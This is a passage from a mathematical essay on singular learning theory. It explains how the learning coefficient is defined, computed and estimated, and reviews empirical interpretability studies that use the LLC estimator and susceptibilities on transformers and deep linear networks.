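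**By resolution.** Three blow-ups in a row lead to coordinates s and t with x = s³t² and y = s²t. Substituting them gives

$$K = s^{12}\,t^{6}\,(t-1)^2$$

and the substitution stretches area by s⁴t². Near t = 1 one uses t − 1 as the coordinate instead of t. The rule (h+1)/(2k) then gives one candidate for each factor.

| Factor of K | Power in K | Power in the stretching factor | Candidate for λ |
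|---|---|---|---|
| s | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| t | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| t − 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The other patches add only one new factor, which also gives 1/2. The minimum is 5/12, and only one coordinate reaches it, so m = 1 as before. Leaving out the Jacobian would give 1/12 instead of 5/12.

Near any other point on the curve, K behaves like the square of one coordinate, so λ is 1/2. The cusp therefore has a slightly smaller learning coefficient than the other points on the curve. With n = 1,000,000 data points, a small disc around the cusp holds about n^(1/12) ≈ 3 times as much of the posterior as a similar disc elsewhere on the curve, up to a constant factor.

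### Why area estimates don't scale

Half of the area calculation can be done more simply. Since (x² − y³)² is at most 2x⁴ + 2y⁶, the region where K is small contains the region where x⁴ + y⁶ is small. The learning coefficient for that sum is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, so λ is at most 5/12.

Upper bounds like this one are often easy to prove, because exhibiting a large set of good parameters is enough. Showing that λ is no smaller is harder, because it requires checking that no other region contributes more volume. The shortcut can also overestimate λ. For K = (x − y³)², it gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, but the true value is 1/2, because the best parameters form a smooth curve and the volume along its whole length contributes.

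For the cusp, one can draw the curve, see that it has two branches, and guess the right scales for x and y. In a network with thousands of weights, the best parameters form pieces of many dimensions that meet in ways nobody can draw. Each meeting place, and each region between them, may need its own scales in coordinates that mix the original weights. A proof has to cover all of these. Blowing up finds the scales systematically, and the process is guaranteed to end.

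Measuring the volume by random sampling doesn't avoid this problem. If λ = 50, the fraction of parameters with K below 0.01 is on the order of 10^(−100), so a computer would never find such a parameter by drawing from the prior.

Resolution has its own scaling problem. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which works through the blow-up of (x² + y²)z², notes that Hironaka's theorem guarantees the coordinates exist but doesn't directly explain how to find them. In his 2024 review, Watanabe notes that Hironaka also proved that a finite sequence of blow-ups always suffices. That sequence can still be far too long for a person or a computer to work through.

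Researchers who compute λ for real models therefore simplify K first. The functions that must vanish at a best parameter generate an ideal, the set of all their combinations, and λ depends only on that ideal. Researchers can therefore replace a messy list of functions with a simpler list that generates the same ideal, and use the sum of the squares of the new functions in place of K. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) develops this approach and shows that λ for a whole parameter space is the smallest of the values at its points. At the time, there was no software for computing real log canonical thresholds.

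### Defining λ without geometry

Defining λ is much easier than computing it. *On real log canonical thresholds* (Saito, 2007), a note written to answer questions from Watanabe, gives a third definition besides the volume law and the largest pole of ζ. The integral of 1/K^α near the best parameters is finite for small positive α, and λ is the value of α at which it stops being finite. For K = w^(2k) this value is 1/(2k), in agreement with the other two definitions. *Subtlety of oscillation indices of oscillatory integrals of real analytic functions* (2025) builds on the same definition.

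Unlike the volume definition, this version does not require the volume to follow a power law, and unlike the pole definition, it does not require ζ to extend to negative z. The point at which the integral becomes infinite always exists, even if it is zero. A short argument also shows that the volume of {K ≤ ε} is at most a constant times ε^α for every α below λ. So one can define λ without algebraic geometry, and a good calculus student could follow the definition.

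This doesn't show that the volume behaves like ε^λ times a power of a logarithm. It may not if K is smooth but not analytic. For example, if K(w) = exp(−1/w²), the set where K ≤ ε has width 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, and λ is zero. Some theorem about analytic functions has to rule this out.

### Substitutes for Hironaka's theorem

With one parameter, a Taylor series can replace Hironaka's theorem, because near each best parameter an analytic K is already a power of w times a positive function, which is the form the theorem provides. With more parameters, there are at least three places to look for a substitute.

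**Bernstein–Sato polynomials** come from the study of differential equations with algebraic methods. For any analytic K there is a differential operator D and a nonzero polynomial b(z) such that

$$D\,K^{z+1} = b(z)\,K^z$$

For K = w², D can be the second derivative, and b(z) = (2z+2)(2z+1), with roots −1 and −1/2. We can multiply ζ(z) by b(z), replace b(z)K^z with DK^(z+1), and integrate by parts to move the derivatives onto the prior. The new integral converges for z down to −1, so ζ is now defined further to the left. Repeating these steps extends it as far as one likes. The prior must be smooth and vanish at the edge of the parameter set, since otherwise the integration by parts leaves extra terms.

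Watanabe mentions this route in the 2024 review as an alternative to Hironaka's theorem for extending ζ. Proving a clean power law for the volume also requires showing that the relevant poles are real, because complex ones could make the volume oscillate as ε shrinks. Masaki Kashiwara's 1976 proof that the roots of b are negative rational numbers establishes this, but it uses resolution of singularities.

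Reading λ off the polynomial can also give the wrong value. When K's parameters are complex, the corresponding threshold is minus the largest root of b, a result that *Jumping Coefficients of Multiplier Ideals* credits to Yano, Lichtin and Kollár. Saito showed that when they are real, −λ is still a root but may not be the largest one.

The difference appears even in an ordinary regular model. For K = x² + y² + z², the sum of the second derivatives of K^(r+1) with respect to x, y and z is (2r+2)(2r+3)K^r. The roots are r = −1 and r = −3/2, and the correct λ is 3/2. Using the largest root would give λ = 1, but that root comes from nonreal solutions of x² + y² + z² = 0, which lie outside the parameter space of a statistical model with real parameters.

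**Newton polyhedra** can give λ from the exponents of the terms in K. Each term gives a point, so x⁴ gives (4, 0) and y⁶ gives (0, 6). The polyhedron is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal from the origin first meets this region at some point (c, c), and in favourable cases with a positive prior, λ = 1/c. For the cusp, the edge runs from (4, 0) to (0, 6), so the diagonal meets it at c = 12/5 and λ = 5/12.

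The favourable cases are those in which the terms along each edge don't cancel in a bad way, a condition called nondegeneracy. K = (a − b)² violates it. The diagram gives λ = 1, but the true value is 1/2, because K is the square of the single coordinate a − b. Strictly speaking, (x² − y³)² violates it too, and the safe procedure is to apply the rule to x² − y³, which gives 5/6, and halve the result. Cancellation between parameters is common in neural networks, where one neuron's output can offset another's.

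When the condition does hold, you can read the substitutions off the polyhedron. They are products of powers, such as x = s³t² and y = s²t. Geometers call this a toric modification. It replaces Hironaka's general theorem with an explicit procedure, and because the procedure yields a resolution, it also handles the noise. Toric geometry is a branch of algebraic geometry, but you can learn this much of it with pencil and graph paper.

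Subanalytic geometry is the most promising way to prove that λ exists without citing Hironaka. Subanalytic sets are, roughly, projections to lower dimensions of sets defined by analytic equations and inequalities. Around 2000, Georges Comte, Jean-Marie Lion and Jean-Philippe Rolin proved that when such a set depends on a parameter, its volume is a combination of subanalytic functions of the parameter and their logarithms. This applies to the set {K ≤ ε}, with ε as the parameter. Near zero, a subanalytic function of one variable is a series in fractional powers, so the leading behaviour of the volume must be a rational power of ε times a whole-number power of log(1/ε).

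That is the volume law, at least for a uniform prior. It gives neither a rule for calculating λ nor a way to handle the noise divided by √K. The theorem also depends on a method for cutting space into pieces on which an analytic function looks like a power of one variable, and this method has much in common with resolution. Whether to call it algebraic geometry is partly a matter of taste, but it is no easier to learn.

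Some work combines subanalytic geometry with algebraic geometry. To describe how a noisy gradient method drifts along the set of best parameters, Larsson used subanalytic geometry to cut that set into smooth pieces according to their values of λ and m. He still used Hironaka's theorem to find how quickly the volume shrinks near each piece.

So the claim that one can prove the formula without algebraic geometry is only partly right. There are other proofs, or near-proofs, that λ exists, and they draw on neighbouring subjects of similar difficulty. Neither Bernstein–Sato polynomials nor the volume theorem is enough by itself to prove the full formula with random data. Purely statistical methods might control the noise by bounding the quotient directly instead of finding coordinates in which it is smooth, but that would take a separate argument.

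### What the informal derivations leave out

Two blog posts try to explain the formula to people who don't want the whole proof. Wuschel Schulz wrote *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe’s Free Energy Formula* while learning the theory from a lecture series, and compares its thoroughness to "an experimental physics lecture". Schulz replaces the loss on the sample with its average, on the grounds that the dataset is large, and assumes without proof that a blow-up always provides good coordinates. The rest of the derivation is analysis using Laplace and Mellin transforms.

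Replacing the sample loss with the average gives the right leading terms, but a large dataset isn't enough to justify this. The term that Schulz drops has a factor of √n, which is 1,000 at a million data points. Dropping it doesn't change the leading terms because the noise also shrinks near the best parameters, and proving this was the second use of the resolved coordinates.

In the comments under the post, one reader spotted a sign error, which Schulz fixed. The same reader pointed out that a positive prior doesn't affect the leading terms and can be ignored from the start. This is correct in the original coordinates. After a blow-up, though, the prior is multiplied by the Jacobian, and a beginner who ignored both would wrongly get 1/12 for the cusp.

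Lin starts later in the argument, with an integral in which K is already a product of powers, so his post doesn't deal with resolution or random data. He is careful within those limits. He found that the statement he had started from fails on an infinite domain, because the integral diverges, and he traced the missing condition to a thesis. He also worked out that the logarithm arises because most of the integral of e^(−Nxy) over a square comes from two long strips along the axes, and comparatively little from the corner where they meet. Later he says that the zeta function is "typically" meromorphic, meaning that it extends to all complex numbers apart from poles. This is always true for analytic functions, but it is one of the things that has to be proved with Hironaka's theorem or a Bernstein–Sato polynomial.

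Lin was sceptical of the zeta function at first but more or less reinvented it by trying small cases. This suggests that a mathematically trained reader can rebuild the analytic half of the proof in a few sittings. Neither Lin nor Schulz tried to rebuild the geometric half.

### Using the formula without the proof

Users of the formula need to know its conditions, but not how to prove that they suffice. K must be analytic, which ReLU networks don't guarantee, and the parameter set must be closed and bounded. For unrealizable distributions, the variance condition must also hold, and Watanabe warns that the free energy grows differently when that condition fails.

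Users are most likely to want to know whether their dataset is large enough, and reading the proof wouldn't tell them. Bhattacharya and colleagues give bounds that hold at every sample size, but only once K is a product of powers, and they don't spell out the constants. For a real network, nobody knows the coordinates in which K has this form, so nobody knows the constants either.

The proof is more helpful to someone who wants to change the method. The estimator of the local learning coefficient raises the likelihood to a power β, usually 1/log n, and Murfet said that other values are fine for theoretical reasons. The inequality that finishes the proof shows why. The noise can change the logarithm of the integral by at most βM²/2, so its effect fades as β gets smaller. The loss term becomes βn times K, so βn must still be large for the posterior to stay near the best parameters. Any β that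 is small while βn is large meets both requirements. Checking this takes some probability and one inequality, and the reader can accept Hironaka's theorem without studying its proof.

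## Which mathematics the empirical interpretability papers use

Most experiments that apply singular learning theory to neural networks start by sampling many slightly different settings of a trained network's weights and recording the loss at each one. Researchers then use the average loss to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), or a covariance to estimate a susceptibility. Getting the LLC from an average loss requires a theorem that depends on resolution of singularities, but defining a susceptibility requires only calculus.

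### Deriving the estimator

The estimator of Lau and colleagues adapts a method for comparing models from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). To derive it, put an inverse temperature β into the free energy:

$$F_n(\beta) = -\log \int e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Setting β = 1 gives the usual free energy. Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor nLₙ(w) inside the integral, and the logarithm turns the result into an average:

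$$F_n'(\beta) = \mathbb{E}^{\beta}[\,nL_n(w)\,]$$

The average is over the softened posterior at inverse temperature β. When β is small but nβ is large, the free energy formula becomes

$$F_n(\beta) = n\beta L_n(w_0) + \lambda\log(n\beta) - (m-1)\log\log(n\beta) + O_p(1)$$

The derivative of the first two terms is nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. Setting this equal to the average and solving for λ gives

$$\lambda \approx n\beta\,\big[\mathbb{E}^{\beta}L_n(w) - L_n(w_0)\big]$$

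Lau and colleagues put the trained weights w* in place of w₀, hold the samples near w*, and set β = 1/log n.

With n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.001 higher than the loss of the trained weights, the estimate is about 72, the value for a regular model with about 145 parameters. An error of 0.0001 in the average loss would change the estimate by about 7.

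The method uses β = 1/log n because it was originally meant for comparing models. At that temperature λ/β equals λ log n, so the average of nLₙ matches the free energy to leading order, and a statistician can compare two models without knowing λ for either. Other small values of β also work for estimating λ. Watanabe showed that λ can be estimated without the loss at the best parameter by sampling at two temperatures and dividing the difference between the averages of nLₙ by the difference between the values of 1/β. For example, if doubling β from 1/13.8 lowers the average by 500, then λ is about 500/6.9, or 72 again.

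### The step that calculus doesn't justify

The derivation above has a gap because the free energy formula limits the size of the leftover term but not how fast that term changes with β. For example, the leftover term could contain 10 sin(log β), which the formula allows because its absolute value never exceeds 10. But its derivative, 10 cos(log β)/β, is of the same order as λ/β, so if λ = 50, the estimator would return anything from 40 to 60 depending on the temperature.

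Watanabe therefore needed a separate theorem. To prove it, he writes the average as a ratio of two integrals and changes both to the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem provides. Each then becomes a gamma function integral, and the ratio Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) is exactly λ. The proof uses algebraic geometry only for the coordinates, which he takes from his earlier work, and the rest is analysis and probability.

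A shorter argument also gives the leading term. The second derivative of Fₙ(β) is minus the variance of nLₙ, so the function is concave, and the slope of a concave function at any point lies between the slopes of the chords on either side. As β shrinks, the noise becomes negligible and the remainder term converges to a constant, so when the temperatures are close enough, both chords have slopes near nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. This argument uses no more geometry than the free energy formula, but it needs a sharper version of that formula than the one people usually quote.

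Watanabe's longer proof also shows that the estimate differs from λ by a random error of about √(λβ/2) times a variable with mean zero. This variable has variance below 1 when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. In that case, for λ = 72 and a million data points, the error has a standard deviation of at most about 1.6.

The multiplicity also causes a small bias. For K = a²b², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, one can do the integral by hand. With a million data points, no noise and perfect sampling, the estimator returns about 0.42 instead of 0.5. The error shrinks only like 1/log n, so adding data barely reduces it.

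The free energy formula applies to a small ball around w*, but sampling inside a ball is awkward, so Lau and colleagues replaced the ball with a Gaussian pull toward w* of strength γ. They conjecture that this version recovers the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they left the conditions and the proof to future work. Some condition is necessary. For example, if a better solution lies at distance 1 and its loss is lower by 0.001, then at n = 1,000,000 that advantage adds 72 to the exponent of the softened posterior, while a pull of γ = 100 subtracts only 50. Other things being equal, the posterior puts more mass near the distant solution. A short run of the sampler will probably never reach it, so the estimate may stay local only because the sampler doesn't explore fully. These are questions about how posteriors and samplers behave, and a probabilist may be better placed to answer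 them than a geometer.

Lau and colleagues prove one new result about the LLC: a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves it unchanged. Such a change stretches volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants, and multiplying a volume by a constant doesn't affect the exponent. The proof uses the change-of-variables formula, which students learn in a second calculus course.

### Stages in transformer training

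Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the estimator to divide training into stages. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses attention heads to move information between positions in a text. They trained a small transformer with two layers and about three million weights, estimated its LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it was briefly flat. They then looked for changes inside the network and in its behaviour.

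| Training steps | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token (a word or part of one) tends to follow which, and its predictions come within 0.3 nats of the best possible for that strategy |
| 900–6,500 | It begins to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token start to form, and the LLC falls |
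| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which let the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text |
| From 17,000 | No significant change |

A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its training also split into five stages. In the third and fourth, from step 40,000 to 320,000, the LLC fell sharply while many weights in the normalization layers went to zero and the model got worse on unusually large inputs.

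The free energy formula motivates these boundaries by analogy. Hoogland and colleagues looked for jumps over training steps like those the posterior makes as data accumulate, and they acknowledge that the general link between the two processes is not understood. They also depart from the theory's conditions in two ways. Their loss counts overlapping stretches of the same text, so it isn't a proper log likelihood, but they compared their estimates with ones from a proper likelihood and found little difference. Weights in the middle of training also aren't at a minimum, so they strengthened the pull toward w* until the estimates were stable. Recognizing both problems required knowing the theorem's conditions, but the fixes were experimental.

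The stages in which the LLC falls fit the analogy worst, because λ increases in the usual example of a jump. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so these stages are consistent with the formula, but Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining them is an open problem.

The match is more impressive the more easily it could have failed. The experimenters chose many of their measurements to suit each model, and some measure of a network will change over almost any long stretch of training. But researchers already knew about induction heads, similar boundaries appeared in repeated runs, and the team reports finding nothing in the last stage of either model. There is fairly good evidence that the LLC tracks real changes in these two networks, but, as the team says, still no evidence that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

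George Wang and colleagues extended the method to individual attention heads in work first released in 2024 and published in 2025. They vary the weights in only one part of the network, hold the rest fixed, and can also measure the loss on a different kind of data. According to Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), this separated the roles of heads in models whose mechanisms were already known.

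Fixing some of the weights produces a smaller statistical model, so the old theorem still applies if its conditions hold. Changing the data is riskier, because the trained weights usually aren't a minimum of the new loss. The λ values for separate heads also don't always add up to the λ for those heads together. If K = (a + b)², then varying a or b alone gives λ = 1/2, but varying both also gives λ = 1/2, because an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other. A user can learn this from the example without any geometry.

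### Susceptibilities

To compute a susceptibility, suppose that one example becomes slightly more common in the data. Let A(w) be the rise in loss when only the weights of one component move. Let ℓ be the loss on one example and L the average loss, and mix in a share h of that example, so that the new loss is (1 − h)L + hℓ. Differentiating the average of A under the softened posterior gives

$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[A]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}[\,A,\ \ell - L\,]$$

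Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility. The proof uses the same kind of differentiation as the average above, and the minus sign comes from the exponent. The result is exact at any sample size for both regular and singular models, and it contains neither λ nor m.

Suppose a model has a single weight w with loss L = w²/2, and one example has loss (1 + c)w²/2. Adding a share h of the example changes the curvature from 1 to 1 + ch. With a flat prior, the average of w²/2 therefore changes from 1/(2nβ) to 1/(2nβ(1 + ch)). If c is positive, the example constrains the weight more tightly than the rest of the data does, so the average falls and the susceptibility is negative.

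Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced this measurement for language models in 2025. In a model with three million weights, they computed a susceptibility for each attention head paired with each token in context, and arranged the results in a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to write the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each linking a group of heads to a group of tokens in context. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the main finding was that one of these patterns linked repeated sequences in the text to the heads that make up the induction circuit.

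Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M, one of a family of open language models. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context, computed a vector of susceptibilities for each, and grouped nearby vectors. This gave 510 interpretable clusters. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used to format text fell into different clusters. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model with 70 million weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The matches are encouraging because the two methods work differently. The lack of matches for the other half is harder to interpret, since a cluster without a match may be spurious, the autoencoder may have missed it, or the two models may differ.

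They explain the clusters with linear algebra. They decompose the true distribution of next tokens into modes, which are patterns such as "sentences that end here can continue with a capital letter". Covariance is linear, so a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they end up close together. Nobody can compute the modes because the true distribution of text is unknown, so it remains a hypothesis that a given cluster reflects a particular mode.

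*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) inverts the calculation. If a matrix χ of susceptibilities turns a small change in the data, dh, into a change in the network's structure, dμ = χ dh, then a researcher who wants a certain dμ can solve for dh. Among the data changes whose predicted effect is closest to the target, the pseudoinverse gives the smallest. In the model that Baker and colleagues had studied, giving more weight to tokens the method picked out made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The practical difficulty is again one of linear algebra, because inverting the matrix multiplies a pattern with a singular value of 0.01 by 100, along with any sampling error in it.

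Their second experiment does use the free energy formula. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms classify perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only compares the number of opening and closing brackets, so it would wrongly accept ")(". Since both algorithms have the same loss, the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of the unwanted solution more than that of the wanted one. They found mostly strings that nearly satisfy one of the rules, and retraining with more or fewer of these strings changed the share of models that learned each algorithm.

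Wang and Murfet write that they need singular learning theory both for the LLC and for the framework of posteriors and free energies in which they define susceptibilities. The first reason is sound, since the covariance formula doesn't explain why the posterior should favour solutions with lower λ. The second is weaker, because physicists and Bayesian statisticians used that framework long before singular learning theory existed. Wang and Murfet also assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis, though their results give it some support.

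### Whether the LLC adds anything to curvature

An obvious alternative to the LLC is ordinary curvature, measured by the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues report that statistics of this matrix did not show clear stage boundaries in their regression model. Ji and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They are three computer scientists at UCLA, outside the group that started this line of work.

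They first found the circuit that the model uses to complete strings of nested brackets, without using any geometry. The model chooses the right closing bracket about 60% of the time. They removed parts of the network and used the effects to assign roles to 26 of its 144 components (attention heads and the larger blocks between them). In one check, deleting the directions that they thought stored the list of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at around 60%. They then measured the geometry of every component at all 154 published checkpoints and compared it with these causal effects.

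Their measurement avoids the problem of weights that aren't at a minimum. Instead of the loss on real text, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative. If this divergence is exactly quadratic, with curvature μᵢ in direction i, the estimator becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2 \mu_i}{1 + \tau r^2 \mu_i}$$

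where τ is nβ and r is the typical distance that the Gaussian pull allows. Each strongly curved direction contributes about 1/2 and each weakly curved direction almost nothing. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights. The total curvature is a different summary. One direction with curvature 100 and a hundred directions with curvature 1 have the same total, but at large τ the estimator gives 1/2 for the first and 50 for the second.

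A component can also have directions that contribute to the learning coefficient but have no curvature. If K = w⁴, the quadratic approximation gives a learning coefficient of 0 instead of 1/4. Ji and colleagues looked for such directions by computing the correction from fourth-order terms. Inside the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, the correction was typically 0.032% of the estimate at one of their larger settings of τr². For this model and task, the local estimate depended almost entirely on the curvature.

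They also found that the estimate grew about 16-fold between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, roughly as the 0.6 power of τr², because ever weaker curvatures kept entering the count. The definition of λ requires the exponent to level off, and it showed no sign of doing so in this range. The estimate therefore depends on the scale of the measurement, as critics of the asymptotic theory had warned it might.

The usual sampler, SGLD, caused another problem. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times that weight's typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this made the samples reflect little except the prior. Beyond curvature, the sampler mainly measured how the loss grew far from the trained weights. This growth followed a trend shared by the whole model and did not identify the role of any one component.

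The comparison with causal effects gave mixed results. At the final checkpoint, a more careful LLC estimate ranked the components in much the same order as the effects of removing them (rank correlation 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. Over training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. The correlation was still 0.50 when each component's own causal effect was replaced with the typical effect across the model, so most of the agreement comes from a trend shared across components. The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked the growth of the components in the circuit (0.09, compared with 0.47 for the others).

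These findings are compatible with those of Hoogland and colleagues, because the estimator can pick out boundaries that the total curvature misses and still be another function of the curvatures. But the findings weaken the case that the estimator detects singularities that only algebraic geometry can describe. Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task, and singularities may matter more elsewhere.

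Their own theory also uses calculus. They prove that the LLC of a component is half the number of independent constraints on its weights, provided that number stays constant nearby. This condition excludes points where sets of solutions cross. For example, a model whose output is ab has one constraint at every other point near the origin but none at the origin, so finding the LLC there requires the volume law or a resolution of singularities.

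### How far the formula is enough

| Paper | Quantity measured | Theory behind it | Mathematics the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | LLC of a network | Free energy formula and the theorem on softened posteriors | Change of variables |
| Hoogland and colleagues | LLC during training | The same, partly as an analogy | Smoothing a curve and finding where it is flat |
| Gordon and colleagues | Susceptibilities of tokens | Derivative of a posterior average | Singular value decomposition, clustering |
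| Wang and Murfet | Susceptibilities, LLC of rival solutions | The same derivative, and the free energy formula for the bracket task | Pseudoinverse |
| Ji and colleagues | LLC estimate and curvature of components | Volume law | Taylor expansions, numerical linear algebra |

None of the central arguments in these papers requires constructing a resolution of singularities. In that sense, people who say that the free energy formula is enough for empirical work are right. Work on susceptibilities needs even less, because one can define, estimate and invert them without mentioning λ.

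But experimenters need to know more than the formula. It doesn't justify the estimator without a further theorem, and neither the formula nor that theorem shows whether SGLD has stayed near the trained weights. The most serious doubts about the measurements concern sampling and curvature, so an experimenter with a month to study would probably find numerical linear algebra and sampling methods more useful than Hironaka's theorem.

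Researchers in other fields had also come close to the same measurement. Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles a flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory. Both average the rise in loss when one perturbs the weights. They add that LaMont and Wiggins had connected the learning coefficient to heat capacity in 2019, and that a separate group proposed a related finite-sample quantity, the "learning capacity", at about the same time as the LLC. So researchers could have arrived at something like the estimator without algebraic geometry, but they would have had less reason to scale it by n/log n or to read the result as a volume exponent.

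Outside the group, the LLC is one tool among many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations and covers the LLC in a short appendix entry, between the basics of causal inference and information theory. Scientists in other fields had been using Watanabe's methods for years, and Lau and colleagues cite examples from epidemiology, ecology and astronomy.

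The papers are weaker evidence about where research ideas come from. Murfet, who trained as an algebraic geometer, co-wrote the papers on the LLC, training stages, susceptibilities, spectroscopy and patterning. According to the contribution statement of Hoogland and colleagues, he had the original idea of using degeneracy to divide training into stages, Susan Wei, a statistician, advised on the estimator's assumptions, and others led the coding and experiments. The team also cites René Thom's work on how degenerate points of a function shape development in nature, a subject close to singularity theory. Someone who had never studied singularities might have run the same experiment, but might not have thought to look for flat places in an LLC curve.

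Ji and colleagues provide a partial comparison, since they chose their own question and answered it with tools from interpretability and numerical linear algebra. They found problems with the sampler that matter to everyone who uses it. But mathematicians had already defined the quantity they were testing and derived the estimator they used. To find out how much a geometer contributes to the choice of questions, we would need several groups that started without one and had to choose for themselves what to measure.

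## Tests against learning coefficients known exactly

No existing theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's posterior, but researchers can check the estimator on models whose learning coefficients are known exactly. Deep linear networks are the largest such models.

### Deep linear networks and Aoyagi's formula

A deep linear network multiplies its input x by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step between them, so with N layers the output is W_N···W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many lists of matrices have the same product, so the set of best parameters can be complicated even though the function is simple.

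In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for λ that covers any number of layers of any widths. In general, one first has to work out which of the narrowest layers matter. If every layer has width d, the formula reduces to

$$\lambda = \frac{r(2d-r)}{2} + \frac{(N+1)(d-r)^2 + s(N-s)}{4N}$$

where r is the rank of the true function (the number of independent directions in its output) and s is the remainder when d − r is divided by N. It takes r(2d − r) numbers to specify a d × d matrix of rank r, and the first term is half of that. The second term comes from the directions that the true function doesn't use.

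With two layers of width 1, the network computes abx. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to a²b², so λ = 1/2. The smallest case that really involves matrices has two layers of width 2, with 2 × 2 weight matrices A and B and output BAx. It has eight parameters, so BIC would use d/2 = 4.

If the true function is again zero, K is, up to constant factors, the sum of the squares of the four entries of BA. Blowing up the origin substitutes A = uA′ and B = uB′, where A′ and B′ are not both zero. K then gains a factor of u⁴ and the volume element a factor of u⁷, so the first candidate for λ is (7 + 1)/4 = 2.

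The other candidates come from points where one of the matrices, say A′, is not zero. If A′ is invertible, K behaves like the sum of the squares of the four entries of B′, which gives 2 again. If A′ has rank 1, a change of coordinates turns it into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and t, where t is close to zero. K then behaves like

$$b_1^2 + b_2^2 + t^2(b_3^2 + b_4^2)$$

where the b's are the entries of B′. The first two squares contribute 1. The product contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1, so the total is 3/2. That is the smallest candidate, and it agrees with Aoyagi's formula.

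| Rank of the true function | λ | m | Penalty at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 3/2 | 1 | 20.7 |
| BIC, for any rank | 4 | 1 | 55.3 |

The rank 2 row doesn't need a blow-up, because A and B must both be invertible there. The best parameters therefore form a smooth surface, and K behaves like a sum of four squares. The geometry matters when the true function has lower rank, because different families of solutions can cross.

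The gap between λ and d/2 is much wider in larger networks. A network with ten layers of width 100 has 100,000 weights, so d/2 is 50,000. Aoyagi's formula gives a λ of 5,000 if the true function has full rank and 2,750 if it is zero. Adding layers increases the number of weights without limit, but λ for the zero function falls to 2,525 at 100 layers and stays there.

### The first large test

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Zach Furman and Edmund Lau checked their estimates against Aoyagi's formula. They generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million weights. Networks in the largest class had up to 40 layers and widths up to 3,000. Each network's training data was generated from the network itself, so its weights were known to be optimal. For the larger classes, they ran SGLD for 50,000 steps and averaged the loss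 over the last 10%.

The estimates followed the exact values across the whole range of sizes. They stayed accurate when Furman and Lau first trained a network by gradient descent and then estimated the coefficient at the weights where training stopped, which is closer to how people use the estimator. Four of the six size classes had 99 or 100 results, but the class with 10 million weights had 93 and the largest had 54. Some sampling runs had diverged and produced meaningless numbers, and computing power also limited how many networks Furman and Lau tried.

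They also compared SGLD with a slower sampler on a small ReLU network, for which they had no exact value. The slower sampler uses all the data at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. The two methods agreed almost exactly on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, which suggests that using small batches does little harm, at least in a network of that size.

The main practical difficulty was the step size. If it is too small, the sampler stays too close to its starting point and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. Furman and Lau suggest checking how often a self-correcting sampler would have accepted the steps and aiming for 90–95%. The step size needs to be reduced when the acceptance rate is too low, but they mistakenly recommend increasing it.

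The comparison was also inexact, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest learning coefficient of any optimal parameter, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one particular parameter. In the 2 × 2 example with the true function equal to zero, the smallest value is 3/2, but the local value is 2 if A = 0 and B is invertible. An estimate of 2 would be correct at that point but would look a third too high. Furman and Lau knew about this problem and expected the two numbers to be close, but they couldn't be sure.

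### A benchmark with exact local values

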